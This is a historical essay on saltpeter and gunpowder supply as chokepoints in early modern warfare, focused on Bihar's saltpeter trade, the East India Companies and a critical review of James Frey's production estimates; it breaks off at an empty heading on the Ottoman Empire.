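# Saltpeter, gunpowder and gunfounding as chokepoints in the spread of firearms

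## What it took to make guns and powder

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpeter, sulfur and charcoal, and until the late nineteenth century it was the propellant in practically every gun. Saltpeter is potassium nitrate, a white salt that supplies the oxygen for burning and makes up most of the powder's weight. Guns reached most of the world within about two centuries, but the materials and skills needed to make guns and powder were spread much less evenly. Some countries had saltpeter lying on the ground, some had copper, iron or good craftsmen, and very few had everything. A ruler with plenty of guns could therefore still depend on foreign merchants, or on a rival, for the supplies to fire them.

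A state that wanted to arm itself without outside help needed roughly the following:

- saltpeter, sulfur and charcoal, and a mill to grind and combine them into powder;
- iron for muskets, in the broad sense of any hand-held gun with a forged barrel;
- bronze or iron for cannon, the heavy guns that founders cast from molten metal;
- the smiths, founders, powder-makers and gunners themselves.

Skilled gunmakers could be as hard to find as metal. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, stresses how much skill it took to make a barrel that could withstand the explosion. Flemish, German and Italian craftsmen sold their skill and their guns throughout Christendom, and some took their skill beyond it. Sultan Mehmed II hired German and Hungarian cannon-makers for his final assault on Constantinople in 1453. Bronze required copper, which Europe's foundries got from Central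 Europe, and tin, which they got from England, Spain and Germany.

Powder mills were expensive to build. Radburn (2023), in *The British Gunpowder Industry and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, follows five British powder works that opened between 1722 and 1798. The four with surviving figures cost between £9,000 and £13,800 each, while nine Bristol merchants in 1745 spent £4,615 on a slave ship and its entire cargo. One of the works, at Sedgwick in the north-west, had about twenty buildings. Construction took a year or more, during which the investors earned nothing.

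Any item on the list could become a chokepoint, meaning an input that users need, cannot soon replace, and can get only from a few suppliers able to withhold it. States that had guns but relied on foreigners for powder, its ingredients or the guns themselves were import-dependent, but not necessarily helpless. A supplier who withheld an input might stop the user entirely, only slow him down, or just raise his costs.

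### The spread of guns

Guns began in China. Clemson University's *Medieval (about 476AD-1600’s)*, a textbook chapter, traces them to the fire lance, a bamboo or metal tube that used powder to throw flame and projectiles. Europeans learned to make powder from Mongol or Arab intermediaries in the thirteenth century. Peifer dates Europe's first recorded guns to 1327, when Edward III of England fought the Scots, and 1331, at a siege in northern Italy. Indian rulers were gathering large artillery parks by the fifteenth century, according to Frey (2009), in *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain*. When the Portuguese took Goa in 1510, they found an arsenal well stocked with powder. The Ottomans and the Safavids of Persia also built up artillery trains, and Babur, the first Mughal emperor, brought guns to the battle of Panipat in 1526. Portuguese ships had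 carried guns down the coast of Africa, and the Spanish took them to the Americas. By the 1520s, guns had reached every inhabited continent except Australia.

Handwritten letters and travelling craftsmen spread the recipe for gunpowder around Europe well before printed books could. Keeping the recipe secret was therefore unlikely to keep guns from anyone, and a supplier who wanted leverage had to seek it by controlling the materials.

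### What the three ingredients do

Charcoal burns well enough in the open, but the inside of a loaded gun holds almost no air. Saltpeter solves that problem. As it heats up it breaks down and gives off oxygen right beside the fuel, at a higher concentration than in air, so the charcoal burns far more fiercely than it would in a grate. Sulfur catches fire more easily than charcoal, and it melts as it heats, which brings it into closer contact with the carbon. Pitt, in *The £300 Industrial Secret that Changed the World*, compares it to a firelighter, and gives the reaction as

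8C + 3S + 10KNO₃ → 2K₂CO₃ + 3K₂SO₄ + 6CO₂ + 5N₂

When gunpowder burns, its three solid ingredients turn into two other solids and eleven volumes of hot gas. The gas can escape only down the barrel, driving the shot ahead of it.

Pitt's equation is an idealization. It calls for about 84 percent saltpeter by weight, more than powder-makers normally used. In the equation, only about a third of the weight becomes gas. The rest becomes potassium salts, which make the white smoke and the crust inside the barrel. *Gunpowder* (1847), a report of a lecture by the chemist Michael Faraday, states that most of the sulfur becomes potassium sulfide, whereas Pitt's equation shows it becoming potassium sulfate. Burning powder produces some of both.

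Powder burns over a fairly wide range of mixtures, and makers took advantage of this. Faraday's figures were 75 parts saltpeter, 15 charcoal and 10 sulfur. Radburn gives 70, 15 and 15 as the usual mix of the eighteenth century. Buchanan (1986), in *The study of gunpowder making*, found that the mills around Bristol used only 65 percent saltpeter, with equal parts of the other two. All of these fall within Frey's range of 60 to 75 percent saltpeter. Earlier gunners had also experimented. Chemistry World's *Blasts from the past* describes a study of more than twenty recipes dating from 1338 to 1449, which found that the proportions shifted over time. The researchers test-fired some of the mixtures in a replica cannon and think gunners were trading off blast, safety and cost, though other specialists suspect that different sizes of gun needed different powder.

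### Why saltpeter was the costly part

Anyone with trees could make charcoal. The Low Wood powder works, near Sedgwick, got its charcoal from local coppices that also supplied the nearby iron furnaces.

Sulfur was harder to find. It collects around volcanoes, so a country without deposits had to trade for it. Europe had two well-known sources, Iceland and Sicily, and by the eighteenth century British mills bought mainly from Sicily, where forced child laborers mined it. Even so, sulfur was not much of a chokepoint, because it made up only roughly a tenth to a sixth of the powder, kept more or less indefinitely, and there was a good deal of it. Reviews in History's *Saltpeter*, a review of the historian David Cressy's book of that name, describes both charcoal and sulfur as plentiful and cheap in England, while the English had to import saltpeter from the continent at great expense.

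The mills' behavior also suggests that saltpeter was expensive. Buchanan links the weak Bristol recipe to "Guinea powder", the trade's name for an inferior commercial grade that makers kept cheap by limiting its saltpeter content. Radburn singles out saltpeter among the ingredients when he lists the heavy costs that a new works faced before it sold any powder. Two of his five firms had to borrow to buy their raw materials.

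Modern experiments also give some evidence of which of gunpowder's three ingredients were harder to make. The Medieval Gunpowder Research Group, based at a museum in Denmark, has tried to make all three by period methods. Charcoal gave the members little trouble. Sulfur was slightly harder, but they collected it where medieval miners had worked and refined it well enough to use. Their first attempt at saltpeter failed, and they did not produce any until 2013.

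### How saltpeter forms

Nitrogen makes up almost four fifths of the air, but the gas is very inert, and few things in nature combine it into salts. Living things do most of the combining. Animals excrete surplus nitrogen as urea in their urine. Some soil bacteria turn the urea into ammonia, others turn the ammonia into nitrite, and a third group turns the nitrite into nitrate. Rotting plants and dead animals also supply nitrogen for these reactions. Narihiro, Tamaki and colleagues (2014), in *Microbial Community Structure of Relict Niter-Beds Previously Used for Saltpeter Production*, found that archaea, a separate branch of single-celled life, also turn ammonia into nitrite. In two of their nine soil samples, they could detect only archaea doing this. The nitrate then combines with metals in the soil, usually a mixture of potassium, calcium, sodium and magnesium. The potassium salt is saltpeter.

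Nitrates dissolve easily in water and plants feed on them, so in green, rainy country they disappear about as fast as they form. They build up where a wet season gives the microbes moisture and a long dry season then evaporates water from the ground, leaving a crust of salts. Few places have these conditions, and most of Europe had almost no such deposits. Niermeier-Dohoney (2021), in *Rusticall chymistry*, lists the sources known by the sixteenth century: Egypt, south-eastern Spain, the Mediterranean coasts of North Africa and the Middle East, parts of China, and Bihar and Bengal in India. Of these, Bihar combined the right climate with firewood, cheap labor and a navigable river.

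The crust and the rich black earth from old stables were dirt containing a little nitrate, common salt and other impurities, and had to be processed before a mill could use the saltpeter. The basic method was much the same from Japan to England. Workers leached the earth by running water through it to dissolve the salts, then treated the liquid with wood ash, boiled it down and let it cool.

The ash did something quite specific. It contains potassium carbonate, and when this meets calcium nitrate the two swap partners:

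Ca(NO₃)₂ + K₂CO₃ → 2KNO₃ + CaCO₃

When ash is added, the calcium drops out as chalk and the saltpeter stays in the water. Makers had known for centuries that ash improved the product, though no one could have described the reaction before the late eighteenth century. The refiner then cooled the solution. Hot water holds far more saltpeter than cold water does, whereas common salt dissolves about equally well in both, so the saltpeter crystallized as the vat cooled and most of the salt stayed dissolved. For a purer product, the refiner dissolved the crystals and repeated the process. All of this required long boiling at high heat, so a country could have the dung and the skill to make saltpeter but run short of firewood.

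### Nitre beds

People without a natural source of saltpeter could make it in a nitre bed, a managed heap of earth, dung and plant waste in which saltpeter forms over months or years. Workers keep the heap moist, sheltered from rain and open to the air, then leach it like any other nitrous earth. Niermeier-Dohoney traces the method to medieval China and says it spread through India, Persia and the Ottoman lands, reaching Europe by the early fifteenth century. Narihiro and colleagues date the first written description to 1405, in a German military manual.

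Saltpeter can be produced in beds of earth, but the process is slow. The Medieval Gunpowder Research Group's *Making saltpetre* (2013) summarizes trials that Williams published in 1975. His heaps took about six months to produce any significant nitrate and contained around 1.5 percent after eighteen months. Williams put the best yield at "of the order of one per cent" and marvelled that anyone had ever thought of the method. The Group's own bed held about a tonne of material. After some twenty months, the Group leached ten 40-kilogram lots of earth and got about 105 grams of impure saltpeter in total. That would make enough powder for a little over twenty musket shots at the usual charge.

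That result probably reflects the members' inexperience more than the limits of nitre beds. They thought afterwards that they had used too little water and left some of the saltpeter in the earth, and experienced workers must have done much better. Finland exported 433 tons of nitre-bed saltpeter in 1816, according to Narihiro and colleagues, so the method could work on a scale that mattered to governments. But Britain used 647 tons of powder a year in the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763. With yields like Williams's, and no losses in the leaching, supplying the saltpeter for that powder would have meant ripening tens of thousands of tons of earth every year.

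Soil from a saltpeter bed can still turn ammonia into nitrate more than a century after production stops. Narihiro and colleagues found this in samples from beds under the floors of old Japanese farmhouses.

### Natural and artificial saltpeter are the same compound

In his article, Frey mistakenly claims that the force of powder depends on the strength of the chemical bonds in its saltpeter, that these bonds are usually stronger in natural saltpeter than in artificial, and that this is one reason China developed rockets and fireworks instead of shot-firing artillery. The mistake matters because it bears on whether homemade saltpeter could replace the imported kind.

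Potassium nitrate that dried out on a field in Bihar has the same ions and crystal structure as potassium nitrate from a dung shed in Germany, and it releases the same amount of oxygen. Stronger bonds in the saltpeter, if they were possible, would make the powder weaker, because breaking bonds takes energy. The heat of the explosion comes from the new bonds that form in the carbon dioxide, the nitrogen and the leftover salts.

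Purity did vary. Calcium nitrate is the worst impurity because it absorbs so much moisture from the air that it eventually dissolves. Even a small amount makes powder that will not stay dry, and damp powder burns badly or not at all. Sodium salts cause a milder version of the same problem. A careless maker who used too little ash or stopped after one crystallization would have produced poor saltpeter, and if most homemade saltpeter came from such makers, it would have earned a poor reputation. But natural saltpeter also came out of the ground mixed with other salts, as Frey himself notes, and needed refining too. Purifying saltpeter took more ash, fuel and labor, so a country that had to rely on its own dung heaps faced higher costs and a long wait, but could end up with powder as good as any other country's.

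Buyers seem to have treated the two as interchangeable when they had to. The Woolley powder works near Bath normally used Indian saltpeter. For a few years around 1760, in the middle of the Seven Years' War, its records show saltpeter arriving from Danzig on the Baltic, including 41 casks in the Bristol warehouse in 1759. Buchanan reasons that the Baltic climate could not have produced it naturally and that it must have come from decaying waste. (That is an inference from the weather and not from any document about how the Danzig suppliers worked, though it is hard to think of another explanation.)

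### Guns last and powder does not

A decent musket or cannon stays useful for decades with some care, though it can rust or its lock can break. The cheap guns that British merchants sold in Africa were also liable to burst if the powder was too strong. Powder is used up with each shot, so a gun owner has to keep paying for more for as long as he wants to shoot.

According to Radburn, British ships were taking about 200,000 guns a year to Atlantic Africa by the time Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, and had taken an average of a million pounds of powder a year over the previous thirty years. That is roughly five pounds for each new gun, or 350 shots at his allowance of 100 grains (a seventieth of a pound) per musket shot, but the same powder also had to supply the guns already there. European armies used far more. Britain consumed 647 tons a year in the Seven Years' War, enough for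 about a hundred million musket shots, though much of it went into cannon. In the American war of 1775 to 1783, it consumed over 1,600 tons a year.

Suppose a king buys ten thousand muskets and a little over six tons of powder, enough for a hundred rounds each. He is a serious military power until the powder runs out. If the seller then refuses to sell him more, the muskets are useless even though they are in perfect order, and his army has to go back to the weapons it used before. A seller of powder therefore keeps leverage over his customer that a seller of guns loses on delivery.

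Storing powder made governments somewhat less dependent on new supplies. European governments knew that wartime supply was unreliable, so they bought powder steadily in peacetime to build reserves. This is why demand, as Frey finds, did not fall between wars. But reserves took years to build, and powder, which one manufacturer called a "perishable article", did not keep perfectly. Forming it into grains, a technique that Peifer dates to the 1420s, slowed the decay but did not stop it. Refined saltpeter absorbs very little moisture, so a government did better to keep part of its reserve as saltpeter, provided it had a mill to turn it into powder when needed.

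### Five questions for any input

Controlling an input that the other side badly needs does not always give real power. Five questions distinguish fairly well between the cases where it does and those where it does not.

1. How concentrated was supply? This means supply at the point where the buyer actually buys, which may be a long way from where the stuff comes out of the ground. A great many villagers scraped up saltpeter in India. A British mill in the eighteenth century nonetheless bought its Indian saltpeter from one seller, at the auctions that the English East India Company, the chartered London company trading with India, held twice a year.

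2. Could the user make or replace the input, and how fast? Substitution can mean producing the thing at home or using something else in its place. The speed matters as much as the possibility, since a nitre bed that needs eighteen months is no help to an army that runs out in six. Restrictions can also call new producers into being. During the Seven Years' War the British government limited the movement of powder around the country, and in 1762 it banned shipments from Bristol to Liverpool. Radburn credits these limits with encouraging Liverpool's merchants to get their powder made nearby, and the region had two new works by 1764.

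3. Could users stockpile it? A reserve buys time, and what counts is whether it buys enough. Take a country that holds 1,000 tons of powder, burns 600 a year and can still make or smuggle in 200. Its stock lasts two and a half years. If it can get new production going in two, the embargo has cost it money and some anxious months. If it needs four, it is in real trouble from the middle of the third year.

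4. Could the sellers agree to withhold it? Each of them does best if all the others refuse and he alone goes on selling, at the higher price. Agreements of this sort did exist: the London powder-makers ran a price-fixing trust. But at Liverpool, where eleven companies were selling powder by the end of the eighteenth century, the northern mills fell into a three-year price war in 1801 and drove most of their competitors out of town. Withholding is harder still when the sellers answer to different governments, some of which may be on good terms with the buyer.

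5. Did using the input destroy it, or did it last? Powder and saltpeter are at one extreme and cannon at the other, with a good deal in between. A mill lasts, but only runs if someone keeps feeding it saltpeter. A hired founder can go home or take a better offer, though if he has trained apprentices in the meantime, the skill stays behind.

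## Bihar: the largest saltpeter supply and who gained from it

Bihar, a province on the middle Ganges in eastern India, was Europe's main overseas source of saltpeter from the mid-seventeenth century. The Mughal emperors ruled it through a governor, the Nawab. Bihar's rulers had far more saltpeter than they needed, and most of the powers of Europe were short of it. The Mughals seem to have cut off the Europeans only once, for about two years, although this surplus should have put them in a better position than anyone to decide who could fire a gun. The English East India Company, one of Bihar's saltpeter customers, took control of the province in the years after the Battle of Plassey in 1757.

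### Why Bihar produced so much

Bihar's summer monsoon and the long dry season after it were ideal for saltpeter, and the soil held plenty of organic waste for microbes to break down. James Frey points out in *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* (*The Historian*) that people and livestock had lived densely there since the time of the Buddha.

To supply saltpeter in quantity, a region needed workers, fuel and transport as well as the right climate. In Vietnam and Cambodia, saltpeter formed in conditions almost identical to Bihar's, but trade along the Mekong was too undeveloped to make much use of it, and in the early sixteenth century the Vietnamese imported most of theirs from China. Hungary, southern Italy and eastern Spain had saltpeter too, but were short of workers and fuel. Bihar had plenty of both, and when the Ganges was high, barges carried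 150 to 200 tons each down to the ports of Bengal. Saltpeter from other parts of India often had to travel overland first, which made it expensive. In the 1660s, the Dutch paid nearly five times as much for saltpeter from the Coromandel Coast, in the south-east, as for saltpeter from Patna, the capital of Bihar.

### How a nuniya household made saltpeter

The saltpeter makers were the nuniyas, a poor occupational group, mostly Hindu but with many Muslims. They worked with dung and urine, and their neighbors considered them unclean. This helped them in one way, because high-caste farmers who did not want nuniyas near their houses let them take the cattle for a few hours each day to enclosed plots that the nuniyas rented. From mid-July to September, the nuniyas ploughed the urine into the ground. In October, after the rains, they scraped up the crust and boiled it down over wood fires in clay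 vessels. They also stored earth under thatched sheds so they could work all year. The men dug, while the women and children gathered fuel and tended the fires.

Saltpeter production in Bihar was closer to farming than to mining. It was similar to running a nitre bed, except that the climate made most of the labor unnecessary and the saltpeter formed in a few months.

A nineteenth-century British observer estimated that a typical family, working for six to nine months, could make between 634 and 1,155 kilograms of raw saltpeter. Refining removed 40 to 60 percent of the weight, so this would have left between about 254 and 693 kilograms of refined saltpeter.

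Frey puts Britain's powder consumption in the Seven Years' War at 656.5 metric tons a year. If three quarters of that was saltpeter, Britain needed about 492 tons of saltpeter a year. Just 700 to 1,900 nuniya families could have made that much.

The figure for a family's output is one man's estimate from a later century, but a government survey of 1904–05 gives it some support. North India exported 19,439 tons of saltpeter that year from 399 refineries. Bihar had 281 of these, which employed 50,469 workers. If Bihar's refineries were of average size, each worker accounted for about 270 kilograms a year. At that rate, a family with three or four people working could well have reached the top of the earlier range.

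Dutch merchants estimated Bihar's raw output in 1688 at about 6,143 tons. At the same rates, producing that much would have taken at least 5,000 families and perhaps nearly 10,000. Anyone trying to control the supply could hardly have done so by bargaining with each family separately.

### Advances, brokers and licenses

The Nawab and the Patna merchants controlled saltpeter through credit and permits. Agents called asamiyas advanced money to the nuniyas under annual contracts and took repayment in saltpeter. The asamiyas supplied a small group of merchants at Patna, who financed the whole business and dealt with the European companies. A chief merchant ranked above these merchants and held the "saltpeter farm", a right that the Nawab granted each year, usually to the same man.

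Everyone in this chain needed permission. Only a few nuniyas were licensed to make saltpeter, while most were licensed to make cooking salt, which took nearly the same process. Only a handful of merchants and their agents could legally buy saltpeter, and in theory they had to bring all of it to Patna, where the chief merchant sold it to approved customers. Asamiyas posted bonds of up to 1,000 rupees, about five times a Dutch craftsman's yearly wage, to guarantee that they would not take bribes from a rival company.

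The agreement among sellers at Patna held up fairly well for one of its kind. From the 1680s, the merchants usually refused to let the Europeans play them off against one another, and the chief merchant controlled the licenses, so he could discipline anyone who broke the agreement. Supply at Patna was therefore concentrated, even though thousands of families boiled saltpeter in the countryside. The Nawab got revenue from this arrangement and the merchants got a good price, but the nuniyas remained very poor.

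### Dutch and English buyers

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) first shipped Indian saltpeter to Europe in 1618, from the Coromandel Coast rather than Bihar. The Dutch Republic could not get enough from Poland and Russia, and saltpeter also served as ballast that a captain could sell at the end of the voyage. By the 1630s, the Dutch were taking 80 to 110 tons a year from Coromandel.

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) gained entry to Bengal after Dutch engineers helped the Mughals besiege the Portuguese at Hughli, near the mouth of the Ganges, in 1632. In return, the Mughals granted the company low duties and a license to buy saltpeter. By 1645 it had agents in the saltpeter districts of Bihar, and between 1641 and 1656 its plant near the Bengal coast shipped 406 to 609 tons a year.

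The English began buying saltpeter in 1620–21 at Agra, the imperial capital, where the emperor had the right to buy first each season. In 1629, before a campaign in Afghanistan, Shah Jahan ordered 234 tons and left the English and Dutch to compete for the rest. The English had no regular base in Bengal until 1652 and began to rely on Patna in about 1670. In 1688 they bought 815 tons of Bihar's saltpeter and the Dutch bought 1,046.

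The Dutch made large profits from saltpeter at first. Between 1649 and 1654, the price in Amsterdam rose from 37 to 66 guilders a quintal (about 49 kilograms), and the VOC made a profit of nearly 1,000 percent. In the eighteenth century it still made about 200 percent. By 1700 both companies had learned to hold back stocks in Europe to keep the price up, and Frey thinks this affected seventeenth-century prices more than whether Europe was at war. Jha (2013), in *The political economy of the Ganga River*, records that the VOC also paid the Dutch state 1.2 million guilders and 1.5 million pounds of saltpeter for its 1755 to 1774 charter.

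At Patna the companies fought mainly over permits and transport. River pirates, landlords and even the Nawab's officials attacked the saltpeter barges, and in 1715 the English gave up and left their trade to Indian subcontractors. When they came back in 1718, their former agent and a group of merchants had taken over their share. The English recovered it only because the Nawab revoked the agent's grant.

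In 1736 the French, Dutch and English agreed to divide the saltpeter in fixed proportions and shut out the Danes, Swedes and Austrians. The Dutch then took control of the boats that carried it to the coast, so their partners could not move the saltpeter they were entitled to under the treaty. The Dutch raised their own purchases from 978 to 1,631 tons a year.

### An embargo and a rumor

The Ottoman sultan feared that Christian states would use Indian saltpeter against him, so he asked the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb to stop the trade. Jha, drawing on the economic historian Om Prakash, reports that Aurangzeb's chief minister banned saltpeter exports from Bihar in 1692. The ban lasted until 1694.

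The ban seems to have had little effect on Europe. An English pamphlet of 1693 complained that saltpeter cost £8 a hundredweight in England and only a third as much in the Netherlands. The pamphleteer wanted Parliament to let private merchants into the trade and had reason to exaggerate; the English company's own selling price that year was £4.84. The ban cannot explain the gap between the two countries, since it applied to both. The English company had imported nothing in 1691, before the ban began, and only 310 tons in 1692, whereas the Dutch had well-stocked warehouses and the two-year ban was too short to hurt them.

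A rumor of an embargo had a clearer effect. Frey describes talk at Patna, apparently in the early eighteenth century, that the Mughals might grant such an Ottoman request. Prices there roughly doubled and stayed high after the talk ended. He mentions no actual ban, but some merchants would have remembered the one of 1692, which made the rumor easy to believe. The sellers at Patna gained at the expense of the Europeans, who could afford the higher price. If the VOC's 200 percent profit was on the purchase price, the company could pay double at Patna and still sell at a profit in Amsterdam.

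The Mughals also had a good reason not to withhold saltpeter for long, because the Europeans paid for it largely in silver and gold. When the Nawab's demands for gifts drove the English out of Patna early in the eighteenth century, he missed the revenue so badly that he lured them back by promising better treatment. An embargo would have cost him the same revenue, with no prospect of helping Bihar militarily.

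### The Company's monopoly after Plassey

By 1750 Indian merchants had more bargaining power than the European buyers at Patna. Alivardi Khan, who ruled Bengal and Bihar from 1740 to 1756, sold the saltpeter monopoly for limited terms to men such as Amir Chand, who dictated prices to the Europeans. The English company owed Amir Chand and his brother 1.6 million rupees.

The Company got out of this position by force. After Plassey it put its ally Mir Jafar on the throne, and he granted it a perpetual monopoly of saltpeter production. It captured the French trading post in Bengal, defeated a Dutch expedition in 1759, and secured Bihar with a victory at Buxar in 1764. From 1758 to 1763, British ships carried almost all the saltpeter sent from India to Europe. The Company's own official at Patna now collected the charge on each furnace, and the old merchants and asamiyas continued as middlemen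 on the Company's terms.

France lost its Indian supply during a war and had to go back to collecting saltpeter at home. After peace came in 1763, the Company sold to its rivals again, in quantities it set. The Dutch could buy 1,600 tons a year at cost, and more at auction. Frey argues that Britain wanted to earn revenue and make the other powers dependent, not starve them of saltpeter. There is some evidence that this worked. By the 1790s almost all the German states had given up trying to make saltpeter, because Indian saltpeter from England and Holland cost a third as much. The Company could also withdraw a country's right to buy in wartime, as it did when the French and Dutch intervened in the American war.

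The monopoly was a poor business for the Company. In the 1770s it made at most £26,146 a year from saltpeter, and in most years it lost money. The European price fell by half between 1763 and 1793. The British government also required the Company to sell a set amount in England at fixed rates, and under an act of 1791 the price was less than a third of the cost of shipping. Between 1793 and 1809, the Company delivered 25,168 tons to the Ordnance Office, which supplied the army and navy, and about as much again to private mills, losing £436,000 on these sales. The directors were relieved to give up the monopoly in 1811, but the producers resisted the open market, and the Company had to take the monopoly back in 1813.

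Most of the gain therefore went to the British government, which got its saltpeter below cost, and to the powder-makers. Many of the powder mills belonged to influential directors and shareholders of the Company, who had little interest in raising the price of their own raw material. The nuniyas gained least. The Company treated them as smugglers if they made saltpeter without its license or sold it to a private buyer, as it did anyone else. In 1814 a group of nuniyas petitioned British officials for better pay, with limited success.

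### Did India make 70 percent of the world's saltpeter?

Frey believes this monopoly helped to make Britain the first global military superpower. He dates the great change in European warfare later than historians usually do, placing it not in the seventeenth century or earlier but between 1748 and 1793, when armies at last had enough powder to keep up heavy fire for hours. British troops could practise with live rounds, and Britain could arm its allies. Between 1808 and 1811 it sent Spanish guerrillas 336,000 muskets and 60 million cartridges. David Cressy's book on saltpeter also connects Britain's rise as an imperial power with Indian imports, which relieved England's shortage. *The Nitrate That Shaped the World*, a research project on Indian saltpeter from 1700 to 1850, extends the argument to the slave trade and the American fur trade.

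Frey's best-known estimate is that the British controlled 70 percent of the world's saltpeter production in the later eighteenth century. European ships carried about 4,500 tons of Indian saltpeter a year in the 1770s, and he assumes that total Indian output was at least 50 percent more than that, or 6,750 tons. For the rest of the world he allows about 2,800 tons: 1,500 from Europe, 300 from the Middle East and at most 1,000 from East and Southeast Asia.

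Only the export figure is at all firm. The extra 2,250 tons for India's own use is a guess, and it makes home use a third of output. According to Jha, a Dutch report of 1688 put the share of Bihar's refined saltpeter that stayed in India at about 17 percent. If that share had held for the whole country in the 1770s, total output would have been about 5,440 tons. (The 1688 figure is not beyond question either. In that year the Dutch and English together bought less than a third of Bihar's raw saltpeter, so Asian merchants must have exported a great deal for the 17 percent to be right.)

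The European total looks too low on Frey's own evidence. He gives 881 tons for France in 1776, about 958 for Russia on a generous estimate, and 255 for Sweden by 1783. Those three come to nearly 2,100 tons, without Poland, Spain, Austria or Germany. His figure for East and Southeast Asia is weaker still. Half of China's provinces had saltpeter grounds, and he admits that nobody can know what they produced. He infers a low total from the size of a few cargoes and from China's purchases of some Indian saltpeter.

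| Assumption | India (tons) | Elsewhere (tons) | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey's figures | 6,750 | 2,800 | 71% |
| Europe raised to 2,094 tons | 6,750 | 3,394 | 67% |
| India uses 17% of its output at home | 5,440 | 2,800 | 66% |
| Rest of the world makes twice Frey's figure | 6,750 | 5,600 | 55% |
| Both of the last two | 5,440 | 5,600 | 49% |

India was very probably the world's largest saltpeter producer, unless China's output was enormous, but its share of world output could have been anywhere from half to 70 percent. It also seems wrong to credit the British with all of India's output, since in the 1770s they held Bengal and Bihar, not the whole of India. About nine tenths of India's exports, or 4,050 tons, passed through Calcutta, which is 42 percent of Frey's world total.

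The share of exports, though, is a better measure of a chokepoint than the share of production, because importers could buy only what other countries were willing to sell, and most producers outside India used their saltpeter themselves. Russia had about 319 tons a year to export. Danzig, once a major source, shipped only 35 tons in 1771. India's share of the saltpeter for sale was probably well above 70 percent, so the British hold over importers may have been stronger than Frey's number implies, even if that number is too high.

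Several of his other figures cannot be right. He says a typical ship carried 453 cubic metres of saltpeter weighing 1.6 tons, which would make saltpeter only about three times as dense as air. He may have meant 160 tons, which would be 16 percent of the ship's 1,000 tons burden and close to the 135 tons that one Dutch ship carried in 1624. He also says Prussia used 37,146 tons of powder in the Seven Years' War. That is about 5,300 tons a year, eight times Britain's consumption, and would have required almost as much saltpeter as India was exporting to all of Europe in the 1770s. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, since 3,715 tons is about 530 a year. That is roughly twice what Prussia's own mills made, which fits his remark that Prussia bought most of its powder abroad.

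His account of the war years has a similar problem. He puts Calcutta's trade between 1815 and 1830 at about 15,000 tons a year and calls this a third of the wartime amount, which implies about 45,000 tons a year during the wars with France. Yet the Company's deliveries in Britain between 1793 and 1809 averaged only a little over 3,000 tons a year. The individual purchases and shipments he takes from company records seem fairly dependable, but his totals for whole countries and whole wars need checking before anyone relies on them.

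### Why abundance did not make Indian states dominant

The Mughals controlled the saltpeter trade for its revenue and did little to use it to supply their armies with powder. Jha finds no regular system of procurement. Commanders bought saltpeter on the open market when they needed it, and the Nawabs, whose own territory produced the world's best saltpeter, turned to the foreign merchants who bought it there. In 1732 the Nawab at Patna wanted 500 man of saltpeter from the Dutch for his powder mill (a man at Patna was somewhere between 32 and 39 kilograms). In 1743, when Maratha armies from western India were raiding Bengal, the Nawab asked the Dutch for three or four man of powder, enough for perhaps 20,000 musket shots. The following year horsemen came to the gate of the English trading post in Patna and demanded 20,000 man of saltpeter, over 600 tons.

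The Mughals did not interfere much with saltpeter exports, apart from the ban of 1692 and one or two other episodes. Jha thinks that powerful landlords could also buy saltpeter easily, and some of them got better cannon from the Dutch than the Nawab wanted them to have. He thinks the Mughals were unconcerned partly because their army relied mainly on cavalry, which needed little powder. Abundant saltpeter was therefore worth much less to them than to a state whose army depended on it.

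By the time Indian rulers had built armies with more infantry and artillery, the Company held Bihar and was working to keep saltpeter from them. In the 1760s it let its allies make fixed amounts. The Raja of Banaras, for instance, could make about 176 tons a year for local use. Later it pressed rulers to close their saltpeter furnaces and accept an annual allowance from the Company. A ruler who accepted then depended on imports from a power he might have to fight. By the 1790s most nuniyas in territory under British control or influence had stopped working, carried on in secret or joined the Company's own operation. Frey sees this as a major step in disarming India before full colonial rule.

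His main example of the military effect is Mysore, a southern state that fought four wars against the Company. In 1799, the year its ruler Tipu Sultan died and the state fell, the British took the fort of Sadashivagarh on the west coast. They found 100,000 musket balls, enough powder to fire a quarter of them, and no saltpeter. This was less ammunition than a single Company battalion usually carried.

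Sadashivagarh was short of powder, but it was one fort at the end of a losing war, and Tipu may have had better stocks elsewhere. European arsenals also tended to hold too much shot and too little powder, partly because it was better to make powder fresh. The lack of saltpeter is stronger evidence of a shortage, since the garrison could not make powder without it. Even so, Frey considers the fort rather well supplied by the standards of other Indian forts. The fort's stocks are uncertain evidence of how well Mysore's armies were supplied in the field.

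The Marathas are a better test, because they got saltpeter from outside Bihar and still lost the war of 1803–05. Roy (2012), in *History of the Ordnance Establishments of British India*, describes how they brought saltpeter and sulfur from Bikaner, in the north-western desert, and made powder at Agra. Their guns were not much of a handicap either. Their cannon had once lacked screws for adjusting elevation, but European experts in their service added them, and by the end of the eighteenth century the best Maratha field guns were as good as the Company's. A Scottish mercenary named Sangster also made muskets for them at Agra that matched British ones.

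India was not short of metal either. Roy puts its iron output in 1750 at 200,000 tons, about as much as all of Europe outside Russia. He also cites Stephen Peter Rosen's claim that the spiral welds in Indian musket barrels made them stronger than British barrels, so they could take a bigger charge and shoot twice as far. Roy thinks, however, that Indian makers refined their saltpeter badly, which would have weakened their powder. But the VOC usually shipped Bihar saltpeter at only 80 or 85 percent purity and finished refining it in the Netherlands, so a state could fix poor refining with equipment and trained workers.

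The Company had a system for producing the same things year after year. It opened a powder mill at Bombay in 1669, and by 1741 officials judged its powder better than powder from Britain. As wars continued with the Marathas, the Sikhs and other Indian powers, and those powers modernized their weapons, the Company built more powder works, foundries and arsenals. By the 1830s each of its three administrative regions had its own powder works, which generally planned for three years' consumption in peacetime. When sulfur from England deteriorated in storage, the Company bought sulfur in Indian markets, and by 1822 Calcutta had enough to supply the other two regions as well.

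Historians disagree about how much production mattered. Roy suspects that the Indian states' real weakness was their doctrine, meaning how they used their weapons in battle. Jha points to recent historians who doubt that the British had any great military superiority and credit their success to long-term finance and an ability to recruit large armies from Indian labor. The saltpeter accounts fit the financial explanation quite well. For sixteen years, the Company could supply saltpeter to the British government at a loss while fighting wars in India, and still pay its soldiers, most of whom were Indians who could have served someone else.

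## The Ottoman Empire: making powder and cannon from its own resources

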